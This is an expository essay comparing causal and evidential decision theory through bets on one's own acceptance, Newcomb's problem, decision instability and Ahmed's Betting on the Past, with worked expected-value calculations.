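# Bets on One's Own Acceptance in Causal and Evidential Decision Theory

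## What these bets are and how the two theories value them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and values. Its two best-known versions, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, agree about most everyday choices. They can disagree about bets whose payoff depends on whether the agent accepts them, or on some fact she believes is correlated with her accepting.

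McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* opens with one such bet. If you take it, you win $1 if the laws of nature and the past state of the world jointly determine that you take it, and lose $1 otherwise. Suppose you are certain that determinism is true, so that the past and the laws determine whatever you do, but you don't know what you will choose. McNamara finds it perfectly clear that you should accept. If you do, then the past and the laws determined that you would, and you win $1.

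Accepting the bet doesn't change the past or the laws of nature. If the proposition is true, it was true long before anyone offered you the bet, and your acceptance is only evidence of it. Causal and evidential decision theory differ over how much that evidence should count when you decide whether to accept.

### Two ways to value an option

An agent's credence in a proposition is how confident she is in it, as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty. Her conditional credence in O given A is how confident she is in O on the assumption that A is true. The usual definition is a ratio:

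Cr(O | A) = Cr(O & A) / Cr(A)

The ratio is undefined when Cr(A) is 0, so on this definition an agent who is certain that she will decline a bet has no credences conditional on accepting it. Conditional credence also reflects evidence, not causal influence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, getting heads on one toss of a coin of unknown bias raises the probability of heads on the next toss, although the first toss does not affect the second.

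The agent's options are propositions that she can make true by choosing, and exactly one of them will be true. Outcomes are propositions that settle everything she cares about. A bet on a proposition is a decision problem with two options, accept and decline, in which the outcome of accepting depends on whether the proposition is true. For simplicity, we assume that the agent cares only about money and that each dollar is worth one unit to her. The value of an outcome O is v(O).

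Evidential decision theorists rank options by evidential value, V:

V(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) · v(O)

Take each outcome, multiply its value by the agent's credence in it conditional on the option, and add up the products. V is sometimes called news value, because it measures how welcome the news would be that she was going to take the option. Causal decision theorists rank options by causal utility, U:

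U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ O) · v(O)

The symbol □→ stands for a counterfactual, so "A □→ O" means that if the agent were to take option A, outcome O would result. In U, each outcome is weighted by her credence that it would result if she took the option. The idea behind U, with which Gibbard and Harper (1981) begin their theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, is that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. The formula assumes that each option has one outcome that would result from it, which can fail for an option such as tossing a coin. Other causal theorists have versions of U that don't need this assumption and that agree with this version wherever the assumption holds.

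Stalnaker proposed putting counterfactuals into the formula before Gibbard and Harper's paper, in his *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), written in 1972. An act can be evidence for a desirable state without helping to bring it about, and Stalnaker thought that "only an ostrich" would treat such evidence as a reason to act. The letter also discusses a harder case, in which a man gives equal credence to two explanations of why smokers get cancer. One is that smoking causes cancer, and the other is that the genes that dispose people to cancer also dispose them to smoke. His conditional credence in cancer given smoking reflects both the possible causal effect and the possible genetic correlation. Stalnaker thinks he should instead use his credence that he would get cancer if he smoked, which counts smoking's effect under the first explanation but not the mere correlation under the second.

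Usually an act is evidence of the same things it causes, and then V and U agree. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a moviegoer who meets an extortionist in the parking lot. If she pays him $10, he will make sure her windshield is intact when she returns, and if she doesn't, he will smash it, which will cost her $1,000. She has every reason to trust him. Paying is excellent evidence that the windshield will be intact and also keeps it intact, so on either formula the value of paying is about −10 and the value of refusing is about −1,000.

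### Holding the past fixed

U depends on counterfactuals, and people can understand a counterfactual in more than one way. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. On one reading, if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel. So on another reading, if Jim asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help him.

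Lewis calls this reasoning back-tracking, since it goes from a change in the present to a change in the past. He grants that it can be correct in a special context, but he thinks people soon slip back to the standard reading, on which the quarrel would still have taken place and Jim would somehow have swallowed his pride. A non-backtracking counterfactual follows that standard reading and describes what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, with the past held fixed. Causal decision theorists normally use these counterfactuals in U, because a present act has no effect on the past.

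Determinism makes it harder to say what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Lewis calls laws deterministic when any two possible worlds that obey them perfectly and match exactly over some stretch of time match exactly at all times. So if an agent in a deterministic world declines a bet, there is no possible world with the same past that obeys the same laws and in which she accepts. Lewis therefore allows a small violation of the laws. The nearest world in which she accepts matches the actual one in every detail until shortly before her choice, when a tiny miracle occurs, and events run lawfully from then on. In Lewis's own example, the miracle is a few extra neurons firing in Richard Nixon's brain, which leads him to press the nuclear button. The alternative is a world without miracles that differs from the actual one even in the remote past, perhaps by a great deal.

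In this account, a "miracle" is an event in another world that breaks the laws of ours. Nothing can break the laws of its own world, because a law is at least a regularity without exceptions. The world where the miracle happens has different laws, if it has any, and ours are at best almost-laws there. This distinction matters a good deal for the wording of a bet about the laws.

### Newcomb's problem and causal dominance

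The case that separated the two theories came from the physicist William Newcomb, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) presented it to philosophers. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor with a superb record forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone. She knows all of this.

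| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through the case with an agent who is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, whichever option she supposes she takes. For one box, V is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. For both, it is 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. With these prizes, V is higher for one box whenever her confidence is above 50.05%.

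U ranks the options in the opposite order. The prediction has already been made, so on the non-backtracking reading the opaque box would contain what it actually contains, whichever option she took. Let m be her credence that the million is there. Then U is 1,000,000m for taking one box and 1,000,000m + 1,000 for taking both, so taking both has the higher U by 1,000 for any value of m.

That result is an instance of causal dominance, in which one option does better than another in every state that the choice cannot affect. Spencer and Wells define this precisely. A state S qualifies when the agent knows that she has no causal influence over it. This means she knows, for each option A, that S holds if and only if S would hold if she chose A (A □→ S). Take a set of such states, exactly one of which obtains and each of which is compatible with every option. One option causally dominates another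 if, for some such set, it has the better outcome in every state. No causally dominated option can have the highest U.

Dominance reasoning must be restricted to states the agent cannot influence. Otherwise it would imply that the moviegoer should keep her $10, since she is $10 better off not paying whether her windshield is intact or broken, even though whether she pays determines whether it gets broken. Spencer and Wells think it is sometimes rational to choose even a causally dominated option, and they defend taking both boxes on other grounds.

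Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without settling it. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million, which seems like a fairly good reason to take one box. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. They also ask the agent to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to end up with as much money as possible. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether or not she had seen the million inside.

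### Four bets

In each bet considered here, an agent who accepts wins $1 if a proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. An agent who declines neither wins nor loses anything.

| Bet | Wins if |
|---|---|
| Acceptance bet | the agent accepts that very bet |
| Refusal bet | the agent declines that very bet |
| Determined-acceptance bet | the past and the actual laws of nature determine that the agent accepts it |
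| Determined-refusal bet | the past and the actual laws of nature determine that the agent declines it |

Anyone who accepts the acceptance bet wins it. The refusal bet can't be won, since its proposition is true only when the agent hasn't taken the bet. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses a bet on the past devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Kment compares one of its options to betting that you are not taking that very bet, and calls the choice self-undermining.

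The determined bets follow Kment's wording, in which "the actual world" rigidly refers to the world that is in fact actual, even in a sentence about how things would have gone otherwise. To see why this is needed, suppose that the past and the actual laws determine that the agent declines. If she had accepted, then on Lewis's account the past would have been the same until a tiny miracle. Yesterday's state of the universe would have been the same, and "the actual laws" would still refer to our laws. It would therefore still have been true that this state and these laws determine that she declines, so her choice makes no difference to whether the proposition is true.

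If the bet instead concerns "the laws, whatever they are", this phrase picks out different laws in the world with the miracle. If those laws are also deterministic, then together with the past they determine that she accepts there. The proposition would then switch from false to true along with her choice, and the determined-acceptance bet would become a roundabout version of the acceptance bet. McNamara discusses a pair of bets with a "whatever they are" proposition and points out that, if every world under consideration is deterministic, the proposition that you are determined to take one bet is inconsistent with your taking the other. The self-undermining choice could therefore pay only if a contradiction were true. We can't use such a bet to find out what an agent should do when a past she can't influence has fixed whether she wins.

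Some philosophers prefer to keep the laws fixed and let the remote past vary in small ways. Kment offers them a companion bet that refers to the past rigidly but uses "the laws" non-rigidly.

### Accepting, asserting and believing

For an ordinary bet, it does little harm to treat accepting the bet as expressing belief in the proposition. Suppose the proposition is that a coin landed heads last night, and that the agent's choice neither affects how the coin landed nor gives any evidence about it. If her credence in heads is p, then accepting at these stakes is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on either theory. That is positive exactly when p is above one half, so she should accept when she finds the proposition more likely than not.

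The rule breaks down for bets on one's own acceptance because it uses a credence from before the choice, and the choice itself makes the proposition true or false. Let a be the agent's act-credence for accepting, which is her credence, while she deliberates, that she will accept the bet. Suppose a is 0.1. She then has credence 0.9 in the refusal bet's proposition, that she will decline, so the rule values accepting at 80 cents. But if she accepts, she is certain to lose a dollar. The rule undervalues the acceptance bet. She has credence 0.1 in its proposition, so the rule values accepting at minus 80 cents, although accepting would win her a dollar for sure.

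Stalnaker observes in his letter that once you have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it is rational to bet that you will not get the million, whereas if you had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that you would. Choosing differently could have changed the fair odds, but not whether the million was in the box. Such a side bet comes after the choice, and your beliefs are the right guide to whether to take it. An acceptance bet has no earlier choice to bet on, because taking the bet is itself the choice.

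Asserting is an act, like accepting, but it has its own payoffs. In one of Kment's cases, the agent must assert either that a certain principle is true or that it is false. She values asserting a truth at 1 and asserting a falsehood at 0, and nothing else is at stake. Someone who says "I'm going to decline this bet" and then declines has spoken truly but won nothing on the refusal bet, since she never took it. If she says the same words and then accepts, she has spoken falsely and lost a dollar. Believing is a state of confidence that she brings to the choice, not one of her options, and it has no payoff.

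### When two bets win in the same circumstances

If an agent is certain of determinism, then in every circumstance she thinks possible, the proposition that the acceptance bet is on is true exactly when the proposition that the determined-acceptance bet is on is true. In each of these circumstances, the past and the actual laws determine either that she accepts or that she declines. If they determine that she accepts, she accepts, because the laws have no exceptions. If she accepts, they cannot have determined that she declines, so they determined that she accepts. The same reasoning, with "declines" for "accepts", applies to the two refusal bets.

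This argument depends on the agent being certain of determinism. An agent who gives indeterminism a 5% chance must allow that her acceptance might be undetermined, in which case the acceptance bet would pay and the determined-acceptance bet would lose. The refusal bets don't depend on this certainty. Whoever accepts the determined-refusal bet loses whether or not determinism is true, because the past and the laws can't have determined a refusal that never happened.

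There is an intuitive case for an agent who is certain of determinism to value the two bets in each pair equally, since it would be odd to prefer one of two lottery tickets that paid the same prize in exactly the same circumstances. V gives the paired bets equal value, but U need not, because it also depends on what would have happened if she had chosen otherwise. A similar issue arises in Newcomb's problem when the agent is certain that the predictor is right. She then thinks that "I take one box" and "the million is there" are true in exactly the same circumstances, yet her choice brings about only the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists conclude that she is choosing between a million and a thousand, and should take the million. Howard Sobel, a causal decision theorist, holds that her certainty changes nothing, because she would still have done better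 by taking both boxes.

The acceptance bet and the determined-acceptance bet pay differently only in situations that the agent is certain are not actual, such as one where the past and our laws determine that she declines, but she accepts because of a small miracle. Whether that difference should affect what she does is an open question.

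## The causal view: count what accepting would bring about

Causal decision theorists start from the idea that people choose in order to affect something. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, says that agents should choose actions that causally promote good outcomes, even when those actions indicate bad outcomes that they do not cause. On this view, the value of accepting a bet depends only on what accepting would bring about. Anything it reveals about the agent or her past adds nothing to that value, because it was already true.

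The view is most persuasive in medical cases. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a liking for some harmless, pleasant activity. Someone who gives up the activity to avoid evidence that she has the gene still has the same genes, and she has lost a pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as realistic versions of Newcomb's problem.

The encyclopedia also cites two formal results that support causal decision theory. Bacon (2022) shows that agents maximize the expectation of actual value only if they follow the causal theory, and Nielsen (2024) shows that no rival theory respects the value of information. Bacon takes the expectation of actual value to be the basic quantity that should guide action, but an evidentialist need not accept this.

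### What the four bets are worth

We did the calculations for the four bets and the later running bet ourselves, using the formula for U and holding the past and the actual laws fixed. Declining is always worth 0, so an agent who maximizes U accepts when the U of accepting is positive.

Take the acceptance bet first. If she were to accept, she would have accepted, and the bet would win. She is certain of this, so:

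U = 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = +1

The sum does not include her act-credence a, so she should accept whether she thinks her acceptance is nearly certain or has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The refusal bet would lose if she accepted it, so its U is −1, again whatever a is.

The determined bets come out differently. Since she is certain of determinism, her credence that the past and the actual laws determine her acceptance is a, and her credence that they determine her refusal is 1 − a. Her choice has no effect on either proposition. So these are also her credences that each proposition would be true if she accepted. For the determined-acceptance bet:

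U = a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−1) = 2a − 1

For the determined-refusal bet:

U = (1 − a) × 1 + a × (−1) = 1 − 2a

| Bet | U of accepting | When a = 0.1 | When a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance bet | +1 | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Refusal bet | −1 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Determined-acceptance bet | 2a − 1 | −$0.80 | +$0.80 |
| Determined-refusal bet | 1 − 2a | +$0.80 | −$0.80 |

The last two rows are a problem for the causal view. Whenever a is below one half, an agent who maximizes U accepts the determined-refusal bet, even though nobody who accepts it can win. Under the same condition, she turns down the determined-acceptance bet, even though she is certain that she will not both accept and lose. McNamara compares taking the second bet to accepting free money. Arif Ahmed's Betting on the Past, a well-known objection to causal decision theory, relies on the same feature of U.

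She can accept the sure loser without being certain of determinism. Let d be her credence in determinism, and suppose it is independent of what she will choose. Her credence that the past and the laws determine her refusal is then d(1 − a), so the U of the determined-refusal bet is 2d(1 − a) − 1. If d is 0.95, she still accepts the bet whenever a is below about 0.47.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the same complaint applies to her advice in Newcomb's problem. She recommends taking both boxes even when the predictor is infallible and anyone who does so is certain to leave with only $1,000. She can argue that the certainty of losing a dollar is no different.

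There is a difference, though, and it shows up when the states are laid out in a table.

| | Past and laws determine that she declines | Past and laws determine that she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the determined-refusal bet | +$1 | −$1 |
| Decline it | $0 | $0 |

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes does better in both columns. Here neither option causally dominates the other, so the case for accepting depends entirely on how confident the agent is in the first column, which is false if she accepts. The argument from a well-informed friend also fails here. In Newcomb's problem, the friend's advice is the same whatever she has seen. Here, a friend who knew the past and the laws would say "accept" if they determined a refusal and "decline" if they determined an acceptance, so the friend would always recommend the option that the agent is not going to take.

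### Why the prior credence is the wrong weight

The ordinary rule weights the stakes by the agent's prior credence that she will win, so it undervalues the acceptance bet. A student in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar mistake. He decides not to study for his exam because he reasons that the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He treats passing as equally likely whatever he does, but studying makes it more likely.

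*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, explains that the states in a decision table must be independent of the options. Evidential decision theorists require that the options not change the probabilities of the states, while causal decision theorists require that the options not causally influence the states. The student's states meet neither requirement.

A prior credence is an average over what the agent might do. If P is the proposition she is betting on, then:

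Cr(P) = Cr(P | accept) × a + Cr(P | decline) × (1 − a)

The second term covers the cases in which she declines and so has no bet to win or lose. For the acceptance bet, Cr(P | accept) is 1 and Cr(P | decline) is 0, so the average is a. When a is 0.1, nine tenths of the weight is on cases in which she declines. The average measures how likely P is, but not what the bet is worth to someone who takes it.

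Causal decision theorists still use prior credences when the choice has no influence on P. In that case, the agent's credence that P would be true if she accepted equals her prior credence in P, which is why a appears in the formulas for the two determined bets.

An example without determinism makes it easier to see when the prior credence is appropriate. A bet costs $10 and pays $20 if you go for a run tomorrow. Your credence that you will run is 0.7 given that you accept, 0.2 given that you decline, and 0.3 overall. (These numbers imply that your credence that you will accept is 0.2.) Weighting the prize by your prior credence gives 0.3 × 20 − 10, or −$4. V weights it by your credence conditional on accepting, which gives 0.7 × 20 − 10, or +$4.

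To find U, we need to know why people who accept are more likely to run. Suppose first that having $10 at stake motivates you to get out of bed, and that this effect accounts for the whole gap between 0.2 and 0.7. Then 0.7 is the probability that you would run if you accepted, so U is also +$4. Turning the bet down because you probably won't run would repeat the student's mistake.

Now suppose the money doesn't affect whether you run. You will run tomorrow if you are energetic and stay at home if you aren't, and being energetic also makes you inclined to say yes to things today. Accepting is a sign that you are energetic, but it doesn't make you energetic. Your credence that you are energetic is 0.3, so U is 0.3 × $20 − $10 = −$4.

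| Why accepting goes with running | Weighted by prior credence | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting motivates you | −$4 | +$4 | +$4 |
| Energy causes both | −$4 | −$4 | +$4 |

If you aren't sure which explanation is right, U falls in between. Let q be your credence that accepting motivates you, and suppose the other numbers are the same on either explanation. Then U is 8q − 4, and you should accept if motivation is the more likely explanation. Stalnaker's smoker, who is unsure whether the explanation of cancer is causal or genetic, should reason the same way.

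This seems to me the causal view's best case among bets of this sort, because the two explanations seem to justify different choices. Someone deciding whether to bet $10 has good reason to ask whether the bet will get her running.

### When the credence moves

So far a has been held fixed. But as an agent deliberates, she learns which way she is leaning. For the determined bets, and for the running bet when energy is the cause, her leaning is also evidence about whether she would win. Some philosophers doubt that a deliberating agent can have any credence about her own choice, but we will assume for now that she can.

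Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, describes deliberation as a series of small revisions. At each moment, the agent's beliefs determine how she values each option. Those values give her reason to change her beliefs about what she will do, which changes the values, and so on. In Brian Skyrms's phrase, a rule for these revisions "seeks the good" if it raises her credence in an act exactly when that act looks better than what she currently expects from the decision as a whole. With two options, such a rule moves her towards whichever has the higher U.

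Under one simple rule of that kind, the agent adds a tenth of the U of accepting to a in each round, so a falls if U is negative. She stops if a reaches 0 or 1.

With the determined-acceptance bet, suppose she starts at 0.6. U is 0.2, so she moves to 0.62. U is now 0.24, so she moves to 0.644. Her distance from one half grows by a fifth each round until she is certain that she will accept. If she starts at 0.4, she moves down to 0 in the same way. At exactly one half, U is 0 and she stays there, but any deviation, however small, grows until she reaches 0 or 1. So 0 and 1 are stable resting points, and one half is unstable.

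The determined-refusal bet has the opposite pattern. If she starts at 0.2, U is 0.6, and she moves to 0.26 and then 0.308. Her distance from one half shrinks by a fifth each time. If she starts above one half, U is negative and she moves down. Her only stable resting point is one half, where accepting and declining look equally good.

The size of the steps matters too. If she added the whole of U in each round, she would jump from 0.2 to 0.8 and back forever. Armendt points out that an agent who revises continuously avoids these swings, and that one who revises in steps will still settle down if the steps shrink suitably.

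The running bet behaves like the determined-acceptance bet when energy is the cause. As long as the conditional credences stay at 0.7 and 0.2, your overall credence that you will run is 0.2 + 0.5a, so U is 10a − 6, which is zero when a is 0.6. If a starts at 0.2, deliberation leads you to decline. If a starts at 0.7, deliberation leads you to accept, and U rises to +$4, in agreement with V. Two people who differ only in how likely they initially think they are to accept can therefore end up making different choices. If accepting motivates you to run instead, U is +$4 throughout, wherever a starts.

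A decision is self-reinforcing if leaning towards an option makes that option look better, and self-frustrating if leaning towards it makes it look worse. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) ask what a person ought to do given what she believes. If you are hungry at a party and someone offers you delicious-looking hors d'oeuvres, you ought in this sense to eat them, even if they in fact contain botulism. Hare and Hedden argue against any theory that implies what they call Decision Dependence, the claim that what you ought to do at a certain time sometimes depends on what you believe you will do at that time.

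Causal decision theory implies that an agent ought to accept the determined-refusal bet at a = 0.1 and decline it at a = 0.9, though nothing else about her situation has changed. This result is uncomfortable because she is trying to decide what to do, and the answer depends on a guess about what she will do.

Armendt's reply, which applies here, is that a rational choice should rest on all of your relevant beliefs at the time, and these can include beliefs about what you are about to do. If the theory's advice changes as you deliberate, that is because you have new information, and the earlier advice was right for the beliefs you had then. Evidential decision theorists avoid Decision Dependence for the bets considered here, because V does not vary with a. The drawback is that V is +$4 for the running bet on both explanations, so it does not distinguish being motivated from merely being energetic.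 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare and Hedden favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so they may not mind this drawback.

### Choosing when every option undermines itself

Decision instability occurs when leaning towards an option gives the agent reason to prefer another. The standard example is Gibbard and Harper's story of the man who met Death in Damascus. Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man knows that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago from very reliable predictions, and that he will die if and only if the book lists the city he is in. If he leans towards fleeing to Aleppo, he has reason to think the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer, but if he leans towards staying, Aleppo looks safer.

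The determined-refusal bet is unstable in the same way. As the agent becomes confident that she will decline, she also becomes confident that the past and the laws determine her refusal, so accepting looks like a way to win a dollar. As she becomes confident that she will accept, accepting looks like a way to lose a dollar. Unlike the man in Damascus, who will probably die wherever he goes, she can decline and lose nothing.

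Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise using Richard Jeffrey's idea of a ratifiable act, which is an act that is optimal if chosen. On Skyrms's definition, an act A is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative B:

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A)

Here U(B | A) is the value of B after the agent updates her beliefs about the states on the supposition that she does A. If she supposes that she accepts the determined-refusal bet, she is certain that the past and the laws determined her acceptance, so accepting is worth −1 and declining 0. If she supposes that she declines, accepting is worth +1 and declining is still worth 0. Neither act is ratifiable, because each is worth less than the other on the supposition that she does it.

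Skyrms's own example is a Mean Demon, who predicts the agent's choice and punishes her only if he is right. She loses 50 if he correctly predicts act 1 and 100 if he correctly predicts act 2. The two acts have equal U only when her credence that he predicted act 1 is two thirds. She is certain that the demon is never wrong, so she expects to lose 100 if she takes act 2. Yet if her credence that he predicted act 1 is 0.9, act 1 has a U of −45 and act 2 has a U of only −10.

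A short-sighted deliberator may never settle on an act in such a case. Skyrms thinks a deliberator with foresight, who recognizes that no act is ratifiable, "may as well forget about ratifiability" and take the act with the highest current U, even though she expects to regret it. In the determined-refusal bet at a = 0.1, she would accept and lose a dollar.

The trouble with this advice is that the current U of accepting is high only because she thinks she won't accept. Schwarz makes a related point in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, where he notes that a plan may have the highest U for an agent only as long as she believes she won't carry it out. He holds that on any sensible causal theory, you can rationally choose an option only if it has the highest U on the supposition that you choose it. When no option meets that condition, he thinks you must remain undecided. You may still end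 up doing something, perhaps because some process below the level of choice settles it, but you won't have rationally chosen it. This is little help to someone deciding whether to accept a bet, although she keeps her dollar if the offer expires while she is still undecided.

In *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), Joyce takes a different view from Skyrms. As Armendt explains it, Joyce thinks you must take into account any freely available information relevant to your decision before you decide. In an unstable decision, each step of deliberation provides more such information until you reach equilibrium. Your beliefs are good enough to guide your choice only at that point. Your remaining options are then equally good, so you may pick either.

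Armendt objects that deliberation usually takes time that you could spend on something else, so it can be rational to act on your current beliefs before you reach equilibrium. He also notes that the equilibrium can be very hard to find when the payoffs are asymmetrical. In practice, though, he thinks all sides can recommend the same shortcut, which is to recognize that you are in such a case and just pick.

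That is reasonable advice in Damascus but bad advice about the determined-refusal bet. At a = 0.5 the two options have the same U, so on Joyce's view she may pick either. But she loses a dollar for certain if she accepts and nothing if she declines. Gathering all the free information has only made her indifferent between the two.

Frank Arntzenius goes further than Joyce and says a rational person must always be in equilibrium. He treats acting with a credence of one half in each option as a mixed act, roughly like letting a fair coin decide. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases the proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative.

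Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case has almost the same payoffs as the determined-refusal bet, multiplied by ten. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and thinks she probably won't shoot, so she thinks she would probably hit him if she did. But she knows that a certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it. Causal decision theorists seem committed to telling her to shoot. Egan thinks this is irrational, because she would confidently expect shooting to cause the worse outcome.

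Armendt replies that Egan has taken one step of deliberation and stopped for no good reason. Given Mary's original beliefs, the right advice was to shoot. Once she is inclined to shoot, she comes to think she has the lesion, and then the right advice is to refrain. But if she is inclined to refrain, she will think she probably lacks the lesion, and shooting will look good again. On Armendt's view, the rational act is the one with the highest U at whatever point deliberation ends.

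I think this is a good answer to Egan, but it doesn't work as well for the determined-refusal bet, because the intuition that she should decline doesn't depend on where her deliberation stops. At every stage, whatever the value of a, she is certain that she will not both accept the bet and win it. Mary can at least hope to be one of the few people who shoot straight. In Adversarial Offer, a seller who can predict a buyer's choice makes money from a similar weakness.

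### Choosing when every option supports itself

The determined-acceptance bet has too many ratifiable acts. Declining is worth 0 either way, while accepting is worth +1 if she supposes that she accepts and −1 if she supposes that she declines. Each choice therefore looks right once she has made it, even though accepting wins a dollar and declining wins nothing.

Skyrms has an example with the same structure. A Nice Demon, whom the agent believes to be infallible, predicts her act and arranges for her to be rewarded if he is right, with 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. She starts with credence 0.9 that he predicted act 1. Act 1 then has a U of 0.9 and act 2 has a U of 0.2, although she is certain that she will get 1 if she takes act 1 and 2 if she takes act 2.

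Ellery Eells and Jeffrey had hoped that deliberation would bring the two theories together. Harper's *Dynamic Deliberation* traces Skyrms's work on the subject to a 1982 comparison between deliberating with evidential values and deliberating with causal ones. Skyrms used this comparison against that hope. In the 1990 paper, Skyrms uses the Nice Demon to prove that no coherent model of deliberation in which conditional credences change continuously guarantees that the two kinds of value agree at the end, whatever the starting point. If the agent settles on act 1, U ends up at 1 for act 1 and 0 for act 2. V stays at 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2 up to the moment of choice.

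So thinking longer about the determined-acceptance bet doesn't help an agent who starts at a = 0.1. As she becomes increasingly confident that she will decline, the U of accepting falls from −0.8 to −1, and she turns down a dollar believing that she is right to do so.

Schwarz distinguishes two causal theories that differ here. On the permissive theory, you may choose any option that has the highest U on the supposition that you choose it. Both accepting and declining qualify, so she may turn down the dollar. On the best-equilibrium theory, you must choose whichever qualifying option has the highest U, again on the supposition that you choose it. Accepting has a U of 1 and declining has a U of 0, so she should accept, however unlikely she thought she was to accept.

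That answer is more sensible, but the best-equilibrium theory can lead an agent to abandon a plan halfway through. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press a second. A predictor has already predicted both choices. If he predicted that she would press only the first button, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If he predicted anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

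If she chooses a whole plan in advance, the only stable one is to press both buttons and get $10. She can't rationally plan to press only the first, because if he predicted that, she would do better to press neither. But once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so leaving the second button alone is also stable, and it is worth $12. On the best-equilibrium theory she should then abandon her plan and leave the second button alone. On the permissive theory she may stick to her plan.

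It is also questionable whether the best-equilibrium theory is still causal in spirit. Skyrms shows that the U of an act, on the supposition that the agent does it, equals its V. So when several options are stable, the theory ranks them by evidential value. Schwarz likewise explains that a better equilibrium is better because it carries better news about the options the agent has been given. A causal decision theorist who accepts the determined-acceptance bet on these grounds uses good news to choose between stable options, though good news would not lead her to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

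## The evidential view: count what accepting would show

In evidential decision theory, an option's value V reflects what the option is evidence for as well as what it would cause. An agent who is certain of determinism is certain, given that she accepts, that the past and the laws determined her acceptance. So the V of accepting is +1 for both the acceptance bet and the determined-acceptance bet, and −1 for both refusal bets. Her act-credence a doesn't affect these values, as long as it is above 0.

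Her confidence in determinism does matter. Let that credence be d, and suppose again that it is independent of her choice. If determinism is false, nothing determines her acceptance and the determined-acceptance bet loses, so its V is d − (1 − d), or 2d − 1. She should accept it if she thinks determinism is more likely than not. The V of the determined-refusal bet is −1 for any d.

Ahmed (2014) gives the most uncompromising defence of this view in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He opens the preface by calling causality "a pointless superstition", but he argues only that it is pointless. He takes for granted that there are causal relations and asks whether beliefs about them have any special role in decisions. He argues that they do not, and describes his case as consisting largely of schemes for extracting money from people who think they do.

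### Betting on the Past

Ahmed describes one such scheme in his preprint *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Billie has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it, and Suzie must take one of two bets on P.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Billie reads her the slip before she chooses. P is true if the past causes her to take Bet 2.

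Ahmed tightens this rough version. Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P becomes the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she lowers her hand. P now mentions a hand movement but no bet, which avoids the objection that it refers to itself. "The actual world" is rigid, as in the determined bets, so P can be true even at a world where a small miracle makes Suzie raise her hand. She believes that the past and the laws fix what she will do, and also that she is free, at least in the sense that it makes sense to advise her.

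Bet 2 is a determined-acceptance bet with a larger possible loss, and Bet 1 is a determined-refusal bet with a larger prize. The important change is that Suzie can't turn down both.

Her choice has no influence on the remote past. Her credence that P would be true if she took Bet 1 is therefore simply Cr(P), and the same goes for Bet 2. That gives the formulas in Kment:

U(Bet 1) = 10 × Cr(P) − (1 − Cr(P)) = 11Cr(P) − 1

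U(Bet 2) = Cr(P) − 10 × (1 − Cr(P)) = 11Cr(P) − 10

Bet 1's causal expected value is 9 higher than Bet 2's, whatever Suzie's credence in P. To calculate V, the evidential expected value, we need only her certainty about determinism. Given that she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar, so V is −1. Given that she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar, so V is +1.

Causal theorists' remedies for unstable choices don't help here, because this choice is stable. As Suzie becomes confident that she will take Bet 1, Cr(P) falls towards 0. At 0, Bet 1 has a U of −1 and Bet 2 has a U of −10. Bet 1 is the only ratifiable option, and she can settle on it even though she is certain that it will cost her a dollar and that everyone who takes Bet 2 in her position wins a dollar.

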